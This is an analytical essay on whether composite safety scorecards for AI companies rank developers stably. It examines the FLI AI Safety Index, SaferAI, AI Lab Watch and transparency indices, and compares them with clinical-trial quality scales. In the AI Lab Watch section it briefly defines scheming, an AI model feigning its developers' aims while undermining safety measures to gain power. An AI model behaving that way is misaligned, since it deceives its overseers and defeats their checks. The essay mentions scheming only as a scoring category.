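# Do composite safety scorecards for AI developers measure anything stable?

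## What is a composite safety scorecard, and what would make one stable?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card for AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on how they handle the dangers of their own systems. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a US grade-point scale that runs from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The other six scored much lower, with Meta at 1.32, Z.ai at 0.88, Alibaba Cloud at 0.87, xAI at 0.65, DeepSeek at 0.47 and Mistral at 0.33.

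A composite scorecard combines an organisation's scores on many items into one number, grade or rank. The practice is much older than AI. The standard manual, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), cites a count of more than 160 such indices, on subjects from industrial competitiveness to sustainable development.

People read a grade like Anthropic's 2.66 as a measure of safety, of governance, or of whether a company's commitments are sincere. Nihal Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, took first place to mean "the safest AI company in the world". An AFP story on Digital Journal, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), called the index a safety ranking. eWeek, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), advised companies that buy AI to treat the scores as a benchmark of vendors'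 governance, and warned that a good governance score does not show how a model will behave in a given deployment. The institute itself wants policymakers and the public to use the index to tell real safety measures from empty commitments.

The letter grades depend on how scores are rounded. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C, while the text beside it gives a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, and a C+ is worth 2.3. All the letters in the table are consistent with rounding down to the next grade. Rounding to the nearest grade would raise six of the nine: Anthropic to a B-, OpenAI to a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to a D, and xAI and DeepSeek to a D-. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reported that three companies had received failing grades, but only Mistral would have failed if scores were rounded to the nearest grade. The order of the companies is the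 same under both rules, which is a good reason to look at ranks.

### Indicators, domains and weights

An indicator is one scored item, such as whether a company has a published whistleblowing policy. The AI Safety Index has 37. Some are close to matters of record, such as whether the company signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Others call for expert judgement, such as how credible the company's plan is for controlling systems smarter than people. Other scorecards use only the first kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) has 30 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a 1 if the researchers found public documents showing that it had done what it promised.

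A domain is a group of related indicators that gets its own score. The index has six, among them Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Information Sharing. A weight is the share of the total that an indicator or domain receives. With domain scores q₁, q₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, the total is a weighted average:

S = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₖqₖ

The OECD handbook describes weights as value judgements, and choosing equal weights is a value judgement too. Weights can be equal across domains or across indicators, and in the AI Safety Index these give different results. The institute averages the six domain scores, so each domain makes up about 17% of the total. Averaging all 37 indicators directly would instead give Information Sharing, which has ten indicators, 27% of the total, and Safety Frameworks, which has four, 11%.

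A toy example shows what can follow. Two invented companies have scores from 0 to 4 in three domains:

| Domain | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | 1 | 3 |
| Governance | 3 | 3 |
| Public disclosure | 4 | 1 |

With equal weights, A's total is (1 + 3 + 4)/3 = 2.67 and B's is (3 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2.33, so A wins. If testing counts double, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, A's total falls to 2.25 and B's rises to 2.50, so B wins even though neither company has changed. The companies have the same governance score, so A's lead is three times the weight on disclosure minus twice the weight on testing. A therefore stays ahead as long as disclosure weighs more than two-thirds as much as testing.

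A third company that scored 3, 3 and 4 would dominate A and B, meaning it would do at least as well as each of them in every domain. No choice of weights could then rank it behind either one.

A's win under equal weights also shows that the score is compensatory, meaning that a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. A's strong disclosure made up for its poor testing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, has a short proof that every weighted average allows this. Suppose the most important domain has weight w. A system that scores 0 in that domain and a perfect 1 in all the others totals 1 − w, while a rival that scores b in every domain totals b. The system that failed the most important domain ranks higher whenever b is below 1 − w. In the AI Safety Index w is a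 sixth, and a company with five As and an F would average 3.33, a B+. The paper concludes that a composite can rank systems that have already met a minimum standard but cannot show that they meet it.

Some builders reduce the effect by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root. This lowers the total for uneven profiles and makes it zero if any domain scores zero. The OECD handbook describes a long disagreement over whether to combine scores at all. "Aggregators" think a single total captures something real and gets the attention of the press and politicians, while "non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. The aggregators have a point about attention. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the institute's survey of the companies was already affecting their internal discussions. Five of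 the nine companies now answer it.

### Four things "stable" can mean

A ranking might stay much the same when the weights change, when another organisation does the scoring, when different people grade the same evidence, or when time passes. A scorecard can be stable in some of these ways and not others.

Weights are the easiest to test, since anyone with the domain scores can recalculate the total with different weights. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, tests its own weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 for its three pillars. Using equal weights, or a geometric average instead of an ordinary one, changed the ranks of a few countries, particularly in the middle of the table. The index also tests the effect of dropping indicators one at a time. When it dropped the share of low-carbon energy, countries' rank changes added up to 34 places.

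One test of stability is whether scorecards from organisations that chose their own items rank developers in the same order. Scorecards that could be compared include SaferAI's ratings of companies' published policies for managing severe risks; AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's project on how AI companies try to avert catastrophe; and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by a Stanford group. Agreement between them would suggest that the ranking does not depend on one organisation's choice of indicators. Agreement is weaker evidence where scorecards share material. For example, the Future of Life Institute takes the indicators for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, a research nonprofit, and part of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch.

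Stability also depends on inter-rater reliability, which is how closely graders agree when they score the same evidence independently. Outsiders cannot calculate it for the index because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, but some published totals are so close that a small disagreement could matter. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If four reviewers graded one of the six domains and one of them marked Alibaba Cloud a single step higher, say a C instead of a C-, its total would rise by 0.3/(4 × 6), or 0.0125, which is about the size of the gap.

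Stability over time is harder to judge, because a good score should change when a company does. Movement between editions is a fault only to the extent that it comes from the scorecard rather than the company. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth in the December 2025 edition. Seven months later, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. xAI's conduct may have worsened, as reviewers criticised it over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of minors. But the institute had also added two indicators, a reviewer and a ninth company since December, and xAI did not return the survey it had answered before.

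### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Scorecards use different scales, so a C+ on one and 35% on another are hard to compare directly. Ranks are easier. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that tells how closely two rankings of the same companies agree: 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones, around 0 for no relation. The usual version is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

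Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Lane's *Rank Randomization for Association (Spearman's ρ)* works through an example with five items. If the items are companies, one scorecard ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and another swaps the last two, giving 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The differences are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. So ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

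(The formula assumes no ties. Letter grades produce plenty of them, including three Fs in the July index, so the numerical scores are the better input.)

Five companies can be ranked in only 120 different orders, so even a correlation of 0.90 between two rankings could be due to chance. Lane counts five orders that correlate at 0.90 or more with a fixed ranking, namely the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. A random order would therefore reach that level 4.2% of the time. Counting equally strong disagreement as well doubles the figure to 8.4%, which misses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 120.

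The correlation threshold falls as companies are added. The thresholds below, from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient*, are the correlations that random rankings reach no more than one time in twenty. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| Companies | Possible orders | Threshold (5%, one-tailed) | Cost of swapping two neighbours |
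|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.714 | 0.036 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.600 | 0.017 |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | 0.503 | 0.007 |

Scorecards of AI developers mostly cover between five and twelve companies, and with so few, clearing the threshold is weak evidence of stability. If the leader among nine companies drops to seventh place and the others keep their old order, the squared rank differences add up to 42 and ρ is still 0.65, above the 0.600 threshold.

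A high rank correlation can also be misleading when companies fall into groups. Suppose two scorecards place the same three of nine companies at the top, but each orders the companies within the top three and the bottom six independently at random. Their rank correlation would average 0.675. That agreement is real and possibly useful, but it would not help a buyer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI if both were in the top three. A high correlation should therefore be read alongside a list of which companies changed rank.

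### Consistent is not the same as correct

All four kinds of stability concern reliability, the extent to which repeating a measurement would give the same result. Validity is whether a score reflects what it is supposed to measure, which here is safety practice. A measurement can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning.

A scorecard's reliability limits how closely its scores can track companies' actual safety practice. Statisticians express reliability as the share of the variation in scores that is not noise, and in the standard theory a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of that share. If a scorecard had a reliability of 0.64, its scores could correlate at most 0.8 with actual safety practice, however well its makers chose the indicators. Higher reliability raises this limit but does not guarantee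 that the scores track safety practice.

If a scorecard for AI companies consistently measures something other than safety, the obvious candidate is openness. The Future of Life Institute works mainly from public material, and it concedes that this makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Suppose one company tests its models thoroughly but publishes almost nothing, while a rival tests lightly and publishes all its results. Graders working from public documents would probably favour the rival, and that ranking would probably hold with other graders, other scorecards built on the same documents, most sets of weights, and next year's edition. The ranking would be stable, but it would wrongly place the company with weaker testing first.

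Mistral, which came last, made a complaint of this type to Axios. It releases its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that customers can build in their own safety controls, and it argued that the index penalises companies that work this way. Mistral has an interest in saying so, and the index also marked it down for poor results on safety benchmarks, which have little to do with openness. But more consistent grading would not settle the complaint. That would take evidence the index doesn't already use, and the most natural kind, a record of incidents, is one of its 37 indicators.

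## How do the main scorecards turn evidence into a grade?

The five scorecards differ considerably in which companies they cover, which items they score, what they count as evidence, how they score each item and how they combine the scores. The Future of Life Institute gives a panel of experts a large file of evidence and lets each expert decide what matters most. Two research teams instead break their subject into yes-or-no questions and count the yeses. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch fall in between, giving percentages that depend on weights they chose.

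### A panel with wide discretion

The institute picked the nine companies for the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index by looking at the April 11 rankings on Arena, a leaderboard of AI models, and at whether each company was still investing in frontier models. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition to recognize its continued research.

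Staff then gathered evidence up to June 3. Most of it was public: model cards (documents in which developers describe a model and its test results), research papers, company policies, news reports and results on outside safety benchmarks. In April the institute had also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on matters they seldom disclose, such as how they handle whistleblowers, how they use new models internally, and whether the outsiders who test their models have financial ties to them. Returning the survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores it does worse on that indicator and also gives up a chance to fill gaps in the public record.

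The staff sort this material into six grading sheets, one for each domain. Each sheet explains what the indicators cover and why they matter, and lists the evidence on every company. It also summarises relevant parts of the EU's code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and outlines how China regulates AI. Without that outline, reviewers might judge Chinese companies by the practices of countries that rely on voluntary disclosure. The institute offers all this as context and sets no pass marks, but whoever writes the sheets still has a lot of influence over what the reviewers notice.

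Each of the seven reviewers grades only the domains in their own field, and gives every company one letter per domain. The institute defines each grade in absolute terms so that reviewers don't mark on a curve, but it sets no weights for the indicators within a domain. The Current Harms domain, for example, has nine indicators, including four sets of benchmark results, user privacy and military work. A reviewer who gives the most weight to benchmarks and one who gives more weight to military contracts could agree on every fact and still give the same company a B and a D, with both following the instructions. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping them consistent.

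Reviewers' discretion does have an advantage, as Meta's governance grade illustrates. The institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but it also found that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that restricts what someone may say about the company. A reviewer can mark the policy down because of that enforcement. A formula that scored the policy and the track record separately, then added the scores, would give the policy full credit.

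The institute then converts the letters to grade points, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averages the six domain scores. This order of averaging is a choice, and it gives a reviewer more influence in a domain that few others grade. If three people grade one domain and six grade another, each reviewer's grade counts for 1/18 of the total in the first domain and 1/36 in the second.

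The grade-point scale also has a large gap at the bottom. Neighbouring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points apart down to a D-, which is worth 0.7, but an F is worth 0. Getting an F instead of a D- lowers a company's score by about twice as much as any other one-step drop. Reviewers probably had to choose between the two often, since 18 of the 54 domain grades in the July table are Fs.

### Percentages for written commitments

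SaferAI's raters read only safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify and limit severe risks from their models. Companies promised to write these at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the twelve companies that had done so. Six others, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), made the promise but had not published a framework, and SaferAI leaves them out of its table instead of placing them at the bottom. The Future of Life Institute does grade Mistral and Z.ai on safety frameworks, and gave Mistral an F and Z.ai a D-.

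SaferAI's earlier system, introduced in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, gave grades out of 5, and its raters considered all of a company's public documents. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for narrowing the evidence. Companies differ a great deal in how much they publish, so counting everything could favour the larger ones. Model cards vary in detail even within one company. A research paper may also describe something the company did only once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list, but an outsider cannot tell whether the company still does it if its current framework doesn't mention it.

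Because the raters read only the frameworks, they credit promises without checking whether companies keep them. xAI's framework commits the company to sharing evaluation results, yet xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI credits the commitment, but its method doesn't count the lapse. The raters also don't judge whether a promised process is any good. A company can score well for defining the capability level at which it will take extra precautions, even if that level is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

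The raters apply 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The criteria come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, and others adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company has stated the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from a chemical or biological attack.

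A criterion can receive one of seven scores, each with a written definition:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | A partial answer, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | A thorough approach with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail, including edge cases |
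| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends because the raters think that telling silence from a passing mention takes more precision than telling one middling answer from another. Wording also strongly affects the score. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that says it "will", because outsiders cannot hold a company to something it only said it might do.

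The raters weight each criterion by how important they think it is, then average the results. Raising a score from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to a company's total. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, 34% to 33%, so a few such changes could close the gap. On some criteria the raters take the better of two scores, because a company can reach the same goal in different ways. For example, a company that leaves its evaluations to competent outsiders can earn full marks without doing rigorous evaluations itself.

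One researcher made the initial scores for three of the dimensions and another for governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the group revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This procedure reduces inconsistencies, but because the reviewers started from existing scores, it doesn't show how much independent graders would have agreed. SaferAI partly compensates by publishing its reasoning. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it gives the score, the passages that support it, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. Anyone who thinks SaferAI has misread OpenAI's framework can find the disputed sentence, but nobody outside the Future of Life Institute's panel can do the same for a B- in governance.

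SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it rated, the policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and there is no sign that they scored G42 generously. But a company that takes advice from the people who wrote the criteria is likely to meet more of them, whether or not its practices are safer than Meta's.

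According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can follow companies over time. If so, the update applies the same 65 criteria to newer documents. The percentages above come from the paper and predate the update. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

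### One author's weights, and an argument about them

AI Lab Watch (2025) is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. He lists actions that companies could take to prevent an existential catastrophe, groups them into seven categories, and scores seven companies from public information. The table below shows the scores of the three highest-scoring companies as of July 13, 2025. The last column shows each of Anthropic's scores multiplied by the category's weight.

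| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Points added to Anthropic's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 11.9 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 9.5 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 1.4 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0.4 |
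| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Total | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 27.4 |

Stein-Perlman based each weight on both how important the category is for safety now and how much the available evidence reveals about it. Protecting a model against theft by a hostile state, for example, may be vital, but outsiders can see little of what a company does about it. Readers therefore can't tell from that category's 12% weight whether Stein-Perlman thinks security matters less than risk assessment or only that it is harder to observe.

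A category with a large weight can also have little influence on the result. Preventing scheming, in which an AI model pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power, has the second-highest weight, 21%. But all seven companies scored between 2% and 8% on it, so it changes the gap between any two companies' totals by at most 1.3 points. More than three-quarters of Anthropic's total comes from risk assessment and safety research, which together have a weight of 41%.

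Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls" and that he endorsed the words more than the numbers. He later redid the scorecard from scratch and announced the new version on the forum LessWrong in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), where he wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers". He saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

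Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers, since it seemed to him to be more about scores than information. Anthropic ranked first, so his criticism was unlikely to reflect resentment over a low score. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were "much better than nothing and much better than any substitute that currently exists". He knew of no good way to make them less prominent while keeping their value, and he thought more cautious alternatives would fail to convey real information.

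Oliver Habryka, who had helped to design the site, argued that the scores help people find their way through a huge amount of prose. They can look for the categories where companies differ most, or where scores are unusually high or low, and read those parts. Anders Lindström wanted the percentages removed and called it silly to base a score on guesswork. When other readers disagreed, he asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered.

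It is easier to say what a score means for a single item than for a total. SaferAI has defined in words what 50% on one criterion means. Nobody can do the same for AI Lab Watch's 27%, because many different combinations of category scores could produce it. Habryka's defence works for the individual cells of the table, which do direct a reader to the interesting parts, but it gives no reason to add them up. Stein-Perlman's defence is broader, but he argued for the numbers in general and said nothing specific about the weighted total, the figure that depends most on his own judgement.

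The argument is now partly historical because Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he left open returning to it or handing it over. The Future of Life Institute still draws on the site for safety research, and adds newer work and companies that he did not cover.

### Points for yes-or-no questions

A grader who can only choose between 0 and 1 has less room for personal judgement than one choosing between a B and a D. Much of the judgement happens earlier, when someone writes the questions and decides what counts as a yes.

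The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards points for disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators about their flagship models. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about the effects. A company earns a point for publishing the carbon emissions of its training run, however high they are. It earns another for disclosing the five largest government contracts to use the model. A company that listed five military contracts would earn that point, but the same contracts could lower its grade for military use in the AI Safety Index.

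The team wrote detailed rules on what earns a point, and some are stricter than in earlier editions. A company could once get credit for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of development. Other rules are more forgiving. The team asks only for the five largest sources of each type of training data, and doesn't require an exact method for ranking them. A company that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally awards the point as long as the company is clear about the contract.

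Each indicator is worth one point, so a topic with more indicators has more weight. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its training data, five cover the model's risks, and five cover measures built into the model to reduce those risks. When the team split an earlier question on data sources into one about languages and one about subject areas, it doubled the points available for that topic.

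Much of the evidence comes from the companies. The team contacted 23 developers, and seven wrote their own reports on all 100 indicators. They had four weeks, plus up to two more on request. The team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from public documents. For these six, it also built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude to search the same sources. On average, the agent found information that the human searchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the team checked every item by hand.

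Two team members then scored every indicator independently and settled disagreements by discussion. (Kevin Klyman, a lead author, joined Google, one of the rated companies, in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. A colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.) After the initial scoring, all 13 companies saw their scores and could respond. They clarified or corrected information on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend considerably on how much effort companies put in. This is defensible in a transparency index, because a company that answers questions in public becomes more transparent, but it would be harder to defend in a safety rating.

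*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* uses a checklist modelled on the index's first edition, and two researchers worked on both. It covers eight commitments that AI companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as red-teaming and the security of model weights. The 30 indicators keep the wording of the commitments, so the researchers had to decide what would satisfy each one. For example, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams. A company earns that point if it identifies such a team and its documents show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

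They used only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. They excluded news reports, leaks and outside analysis because they thought companies should be able to control their own scores by choosing what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, values investigative journalism because it can reveal what companies have kept quiet.

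Two of the four researchers scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and all four discussed any disagreements. Some of their rules are generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for the commitment on labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they make no models that generate either. That commitment has four indicators, so a company with nothing to label can gain up to 13 percentage points from it. The researchers also give credit for a helpful step even when the company does something else that works against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The rule is consistent, but a reviewer for the AI Safety Index can do the reverse when judging Meta's whistleblowing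 policy.

The final score is the share of the 30 indicators that a company satisfies. OpenAI satisfied 25 and scored 83.3%, while Apple satisfied four and scored 13.3%. Public reporting has seven indicators and rewards for outsiders who report flaws have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. That ratio results from how much detail the White House's drafters put into each commitment, not from a decision by the researchers about importance.

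The table below compares the five methods.

| Scorecard | What is rated | Who grades | Who sets the weights | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine companies, from public evidence and a survey | Seven outside experts, each grading some domains | Each reviewer within a domain; the institute weights domains equally | Evidence sheets, survey answers and average grades, but no individual grades |
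| SaferAI's ratings, Stelling and colleagues | Text of twelve safety frameworks | Four researchers, two scoring and two reviewing | The researchers, by criterion; the four dimensions count equally | Weights, and a score, quotations and reasoning for every criterion |
| AI Lab Watch | Seven companies' efforts to avert catastrophe, from public information | Zach Stein-Perlman | Zach Stein-Perlman | Weights, category scores and explanatory notes |
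| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | What 13 companies disclose, partly in their own reports | Two team members per indicator, with a chance for companies to respond | One point per indicator, so the team's choice of questions | Indicators, scores and a report on each company |
| *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Whether 16 companies' own documents show that they kept their promises | Two researchers per indicator | One point per indicator, so largely the wording of the commitments | Scores, reasons and sources for every indicator |

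## What happened when medicine scored the quality of clinical trials?

Medical researchers gave clinical trials overall quality scores long before anyone graded AI companies. By the mid-1990s they had at least 25 scales. Because a trial produces a result, researchers could check whether the scores predicted anything, and often the scores didn't.

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who receive another treatment or none. Researchers often report the result as a relative risk, which is the risk of a bad outcome in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. If 6% of patients on a new drug get a blood clot and 8% on the old drug do, the relative risk is 6/8, or 0.75, so the new drug has cut the risk by a quarter. A relative risk of 1 means no difference. Some of the studies below use odds ratios, which compare odds instead of risks,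 but a figure below 1 still favours the treatment.

A meta-analysis pools several trials of the same treatment into one average, giving more weight to the more precise trials, which are usually the larger ones. If the trials are flawed, the average will be too. One common flaw is poor concealment of allocation, where the doctors enrolling patients can tell which treatment the next patient will get. They may then steer healthier patients towards the treatment they favour. *Assessing the quality of controlled clinical trials* (Jüni, Altman and Egger, 2001) combined four studies of this flaw. Trials with inadequate or unclear concealment had odds ratios 30% lower on average than trials with good concealment, which made the treatments look more effective.

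Reviewers gave each clinical trial a single quality score to help them decide which trials to trust. They could then exclude trials below a cut-off, give high-scoring trials more weight, or check whether good and bad trials gave different results. Moher, Cook and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing the quality of reports of randomised trials*, a report for Britain's National Health Service, defined quality as confidence that a trial had minimised or avoided bias. But by their account, most scales had arbitrary origins, and many also scored matters unrelated to bias. The scales had between 3 and 34 items, according to the University of Bristol's *Investigating and dealing with bias*.

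The totals varied accordingly. In an earlier study that Moher and colleagues describe, researchers trained themselves on six published scales and scored 12 trials of clot-preventing drugs for stroke. The scores ranged from 23% to 74% of the maximum, and the scales ranked the trials differently. Using the average score as a cut-off would have removed about half of the trials from the meta-analysis. However, another group used two of the six scales on 18 trials of intravenous feeding and got similar rankings from both.

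### Seventeen trials and 25 scales

In 1999 Peter Jüni and three colleagues tested whether the choice of quality scale could change a medical conclusion. They took 17 trials that compared two forms of heparin, the newer low-molecular-weight heparin and standard heparin, for preventing blood clots after surgery. They scored every trial on 25 scales, used each scale to sort the trials into high and low quality, and pooled the two groups separately. The trials and their results were the same each time, so any change in the conclusion came from the scale.

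In the high-quality group, the pooled relative risk of a clot ranged from 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90) on one scale to 0.90 (0.67 to 1.21) on another. From the first result, a surgeon would conclude that the newer drug prevents more than a third of clots, but the second is compatible with no benefit. In the low-quality group the range was wider, from 0.52 (0.24 to 1.09) to 1.13 (0.70 to 1.82).

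With six of the scales, the high-quality trials showed little or no advantage for the newer drug, while the low-quality trials showed a clear one. A reviewer who had picked one of these scales would probably have concluded that poor trials had exaggerated the drug's benefit. With seven others, the good trials showed a benefit and the bad ones showed none. With the remaining 12, the effects were similar in both groups. So quality appeared to matter with 13 of the 25 scales, but these were split almost evenly on whether better trials showed a larger or smaller benefit.

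The study shows that a reviewer's conclusion could depend on which scale they happened to use, and a reviewer who used only one would never have seen the problem. It doesn't prove that any one scale was bad, because many of the intervals overlap and chance can produce differences between two halves of a set of 17 trials.

Jüni's team also tested whether a trial's total score predicted its result, without dividing the trials into groups. None of the totals did so to a statistically significant degree. They then tested three features separately: concealment of allocation, blinding of the people who judged the outcome, and the handling of patients who withdrew. Only blinding made a difference, and trials in which the people judging whether a patient had a clot knew which drug the patient had received exaggerated the newer drug's benefit by 35% on average.

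The study's main evidence for judging components separately is fairly thin. The confidence interval ran from 1% to 57%, and the p-value was 0.046, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. If none of the three features had mattered and the tests were independent, there would still have been about a 14% chance of at least one passing. The result is plausible, since deciding whether a patient has a clot can involve judgement, but the study makes a stronger case against total scores than for that particular component.

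### Was it the scoring, the items or the split?

JAMA, which had published the study, printed letters objecting to it in March 2000. Assendelft, Koes and colleagues (2000), in *Scoring the quality of clinical trials*, agreed that readers should be critical of how much the scales differed. But they had revised their own 1990 scale in response to work by Moher and others, and they complained that Jüni's team had used an old version, which they called an unfair picture of how research groups develop. ter Riet, Leffers and Zeegers (2000) wrote another letter under the same title. Jüni and Egger replied in the same issue, and the following year, in their article with Altman, they again advised reviewers to assess components individually.

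The more general objection was that the 25 scales contained different items. Scales that cover different things can be expected to disagree, so their disagreement is little evidence about whether adding up items is a mistake. In *No role for quality scores in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies*, Whiting, Harbord and Kleijnen (2005) took this to be the critics' argument and removed the difference by answering one 14-item checklist once for each study and changing only the weights.

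Their 28 studies tested whether ultrasound could detect a condition in which children's urine flows back towards the kidneys. Sixteen of them used an injected agent that makes the scan clearer. The rank of one of these, by Bergius and colleagues, changed a lot depending on the weights. The ranks below are calculated from the published scores.

| How the items were weighted | Score of the Bergius study | Rank among 16 |
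|---|---|---|
| One point for each "yes" | 64% | Joint 7th |
| Two points for "yes", one for "unclear" | 71% | Joint 9th |
| More points for items about bias | 76% | Joint 5th |
| More points for items with evidence behind them | 81% | 1st |
| One to ten points, by one author's opinion | 76% | Joint 3rd |

The Bergius study met nine of the 14 items, including all five worth three points in the evidence-based scheme. All five schemes are defensible, but the study would rank among the best available under two of them and as average or a little better under the other three.

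The rankings differed mostly in the middle. Among the 12 studies of ordinary ultrasound, all five schemes ranked the same three studies as the best, in the same order, and the same one as the worst.

Conclusions about accuracy still changed depending on the scoring scheme. For ordinary ultrasound, three schemes suggested that better studies found the test less accurate, and two found no difference. With the injected agent, four schemes suggested that better studies found it more accurate, and one suggested the reverse. Nearly all the intervals included no effect, so these differences might change what a reviewer wrote, but they were hardly firm contradictions.

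The scheme that gave half credit for "unclear" disagreed with the other four. Whiting and colleagues suspected that it favoured poorly reported studies. A study that left out most of its methods could get half credit for each omission, whereas the other schemes treated an omission as a "no". For a scorecard that relies on published documents, the way missing information is scored could therefore matter as much as the weights.

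Twenty years after the heparin study, Stone, Gurunathan and colleagues reanalysed its 25 scales in *Stratification by quality induced selection bias in a meta-analysis of clinical trials* (2019). Unlike the original study, they blamed the splitting of trials into high and low quality rather than the scores, because they thought the splitting created a bias of its own. If they are right, splitting trials by a single component would have the same fault.

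Splitting trials by quality score also loses precision. In an example from Moher's report, five trials of the newer heparin together found that it cut the odds of death by 47%, with an interval of 10% to 68%. The two trials with low quality scores and the three with high scores both favoured the drug (odds ratios of 0.42 and 0.57), but neither group's result was statistically significant alone. Someone who looked only at significance within each group would have missed the benefit.

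The criticism of splitting explains some of the contradictions among the 25 scales. It doesn't explain why the totals failed as predictors, because Jüni's team also tested the scores without splitting and found no association. But with 17 trials, they could have missed a modest one.

### Larger tests

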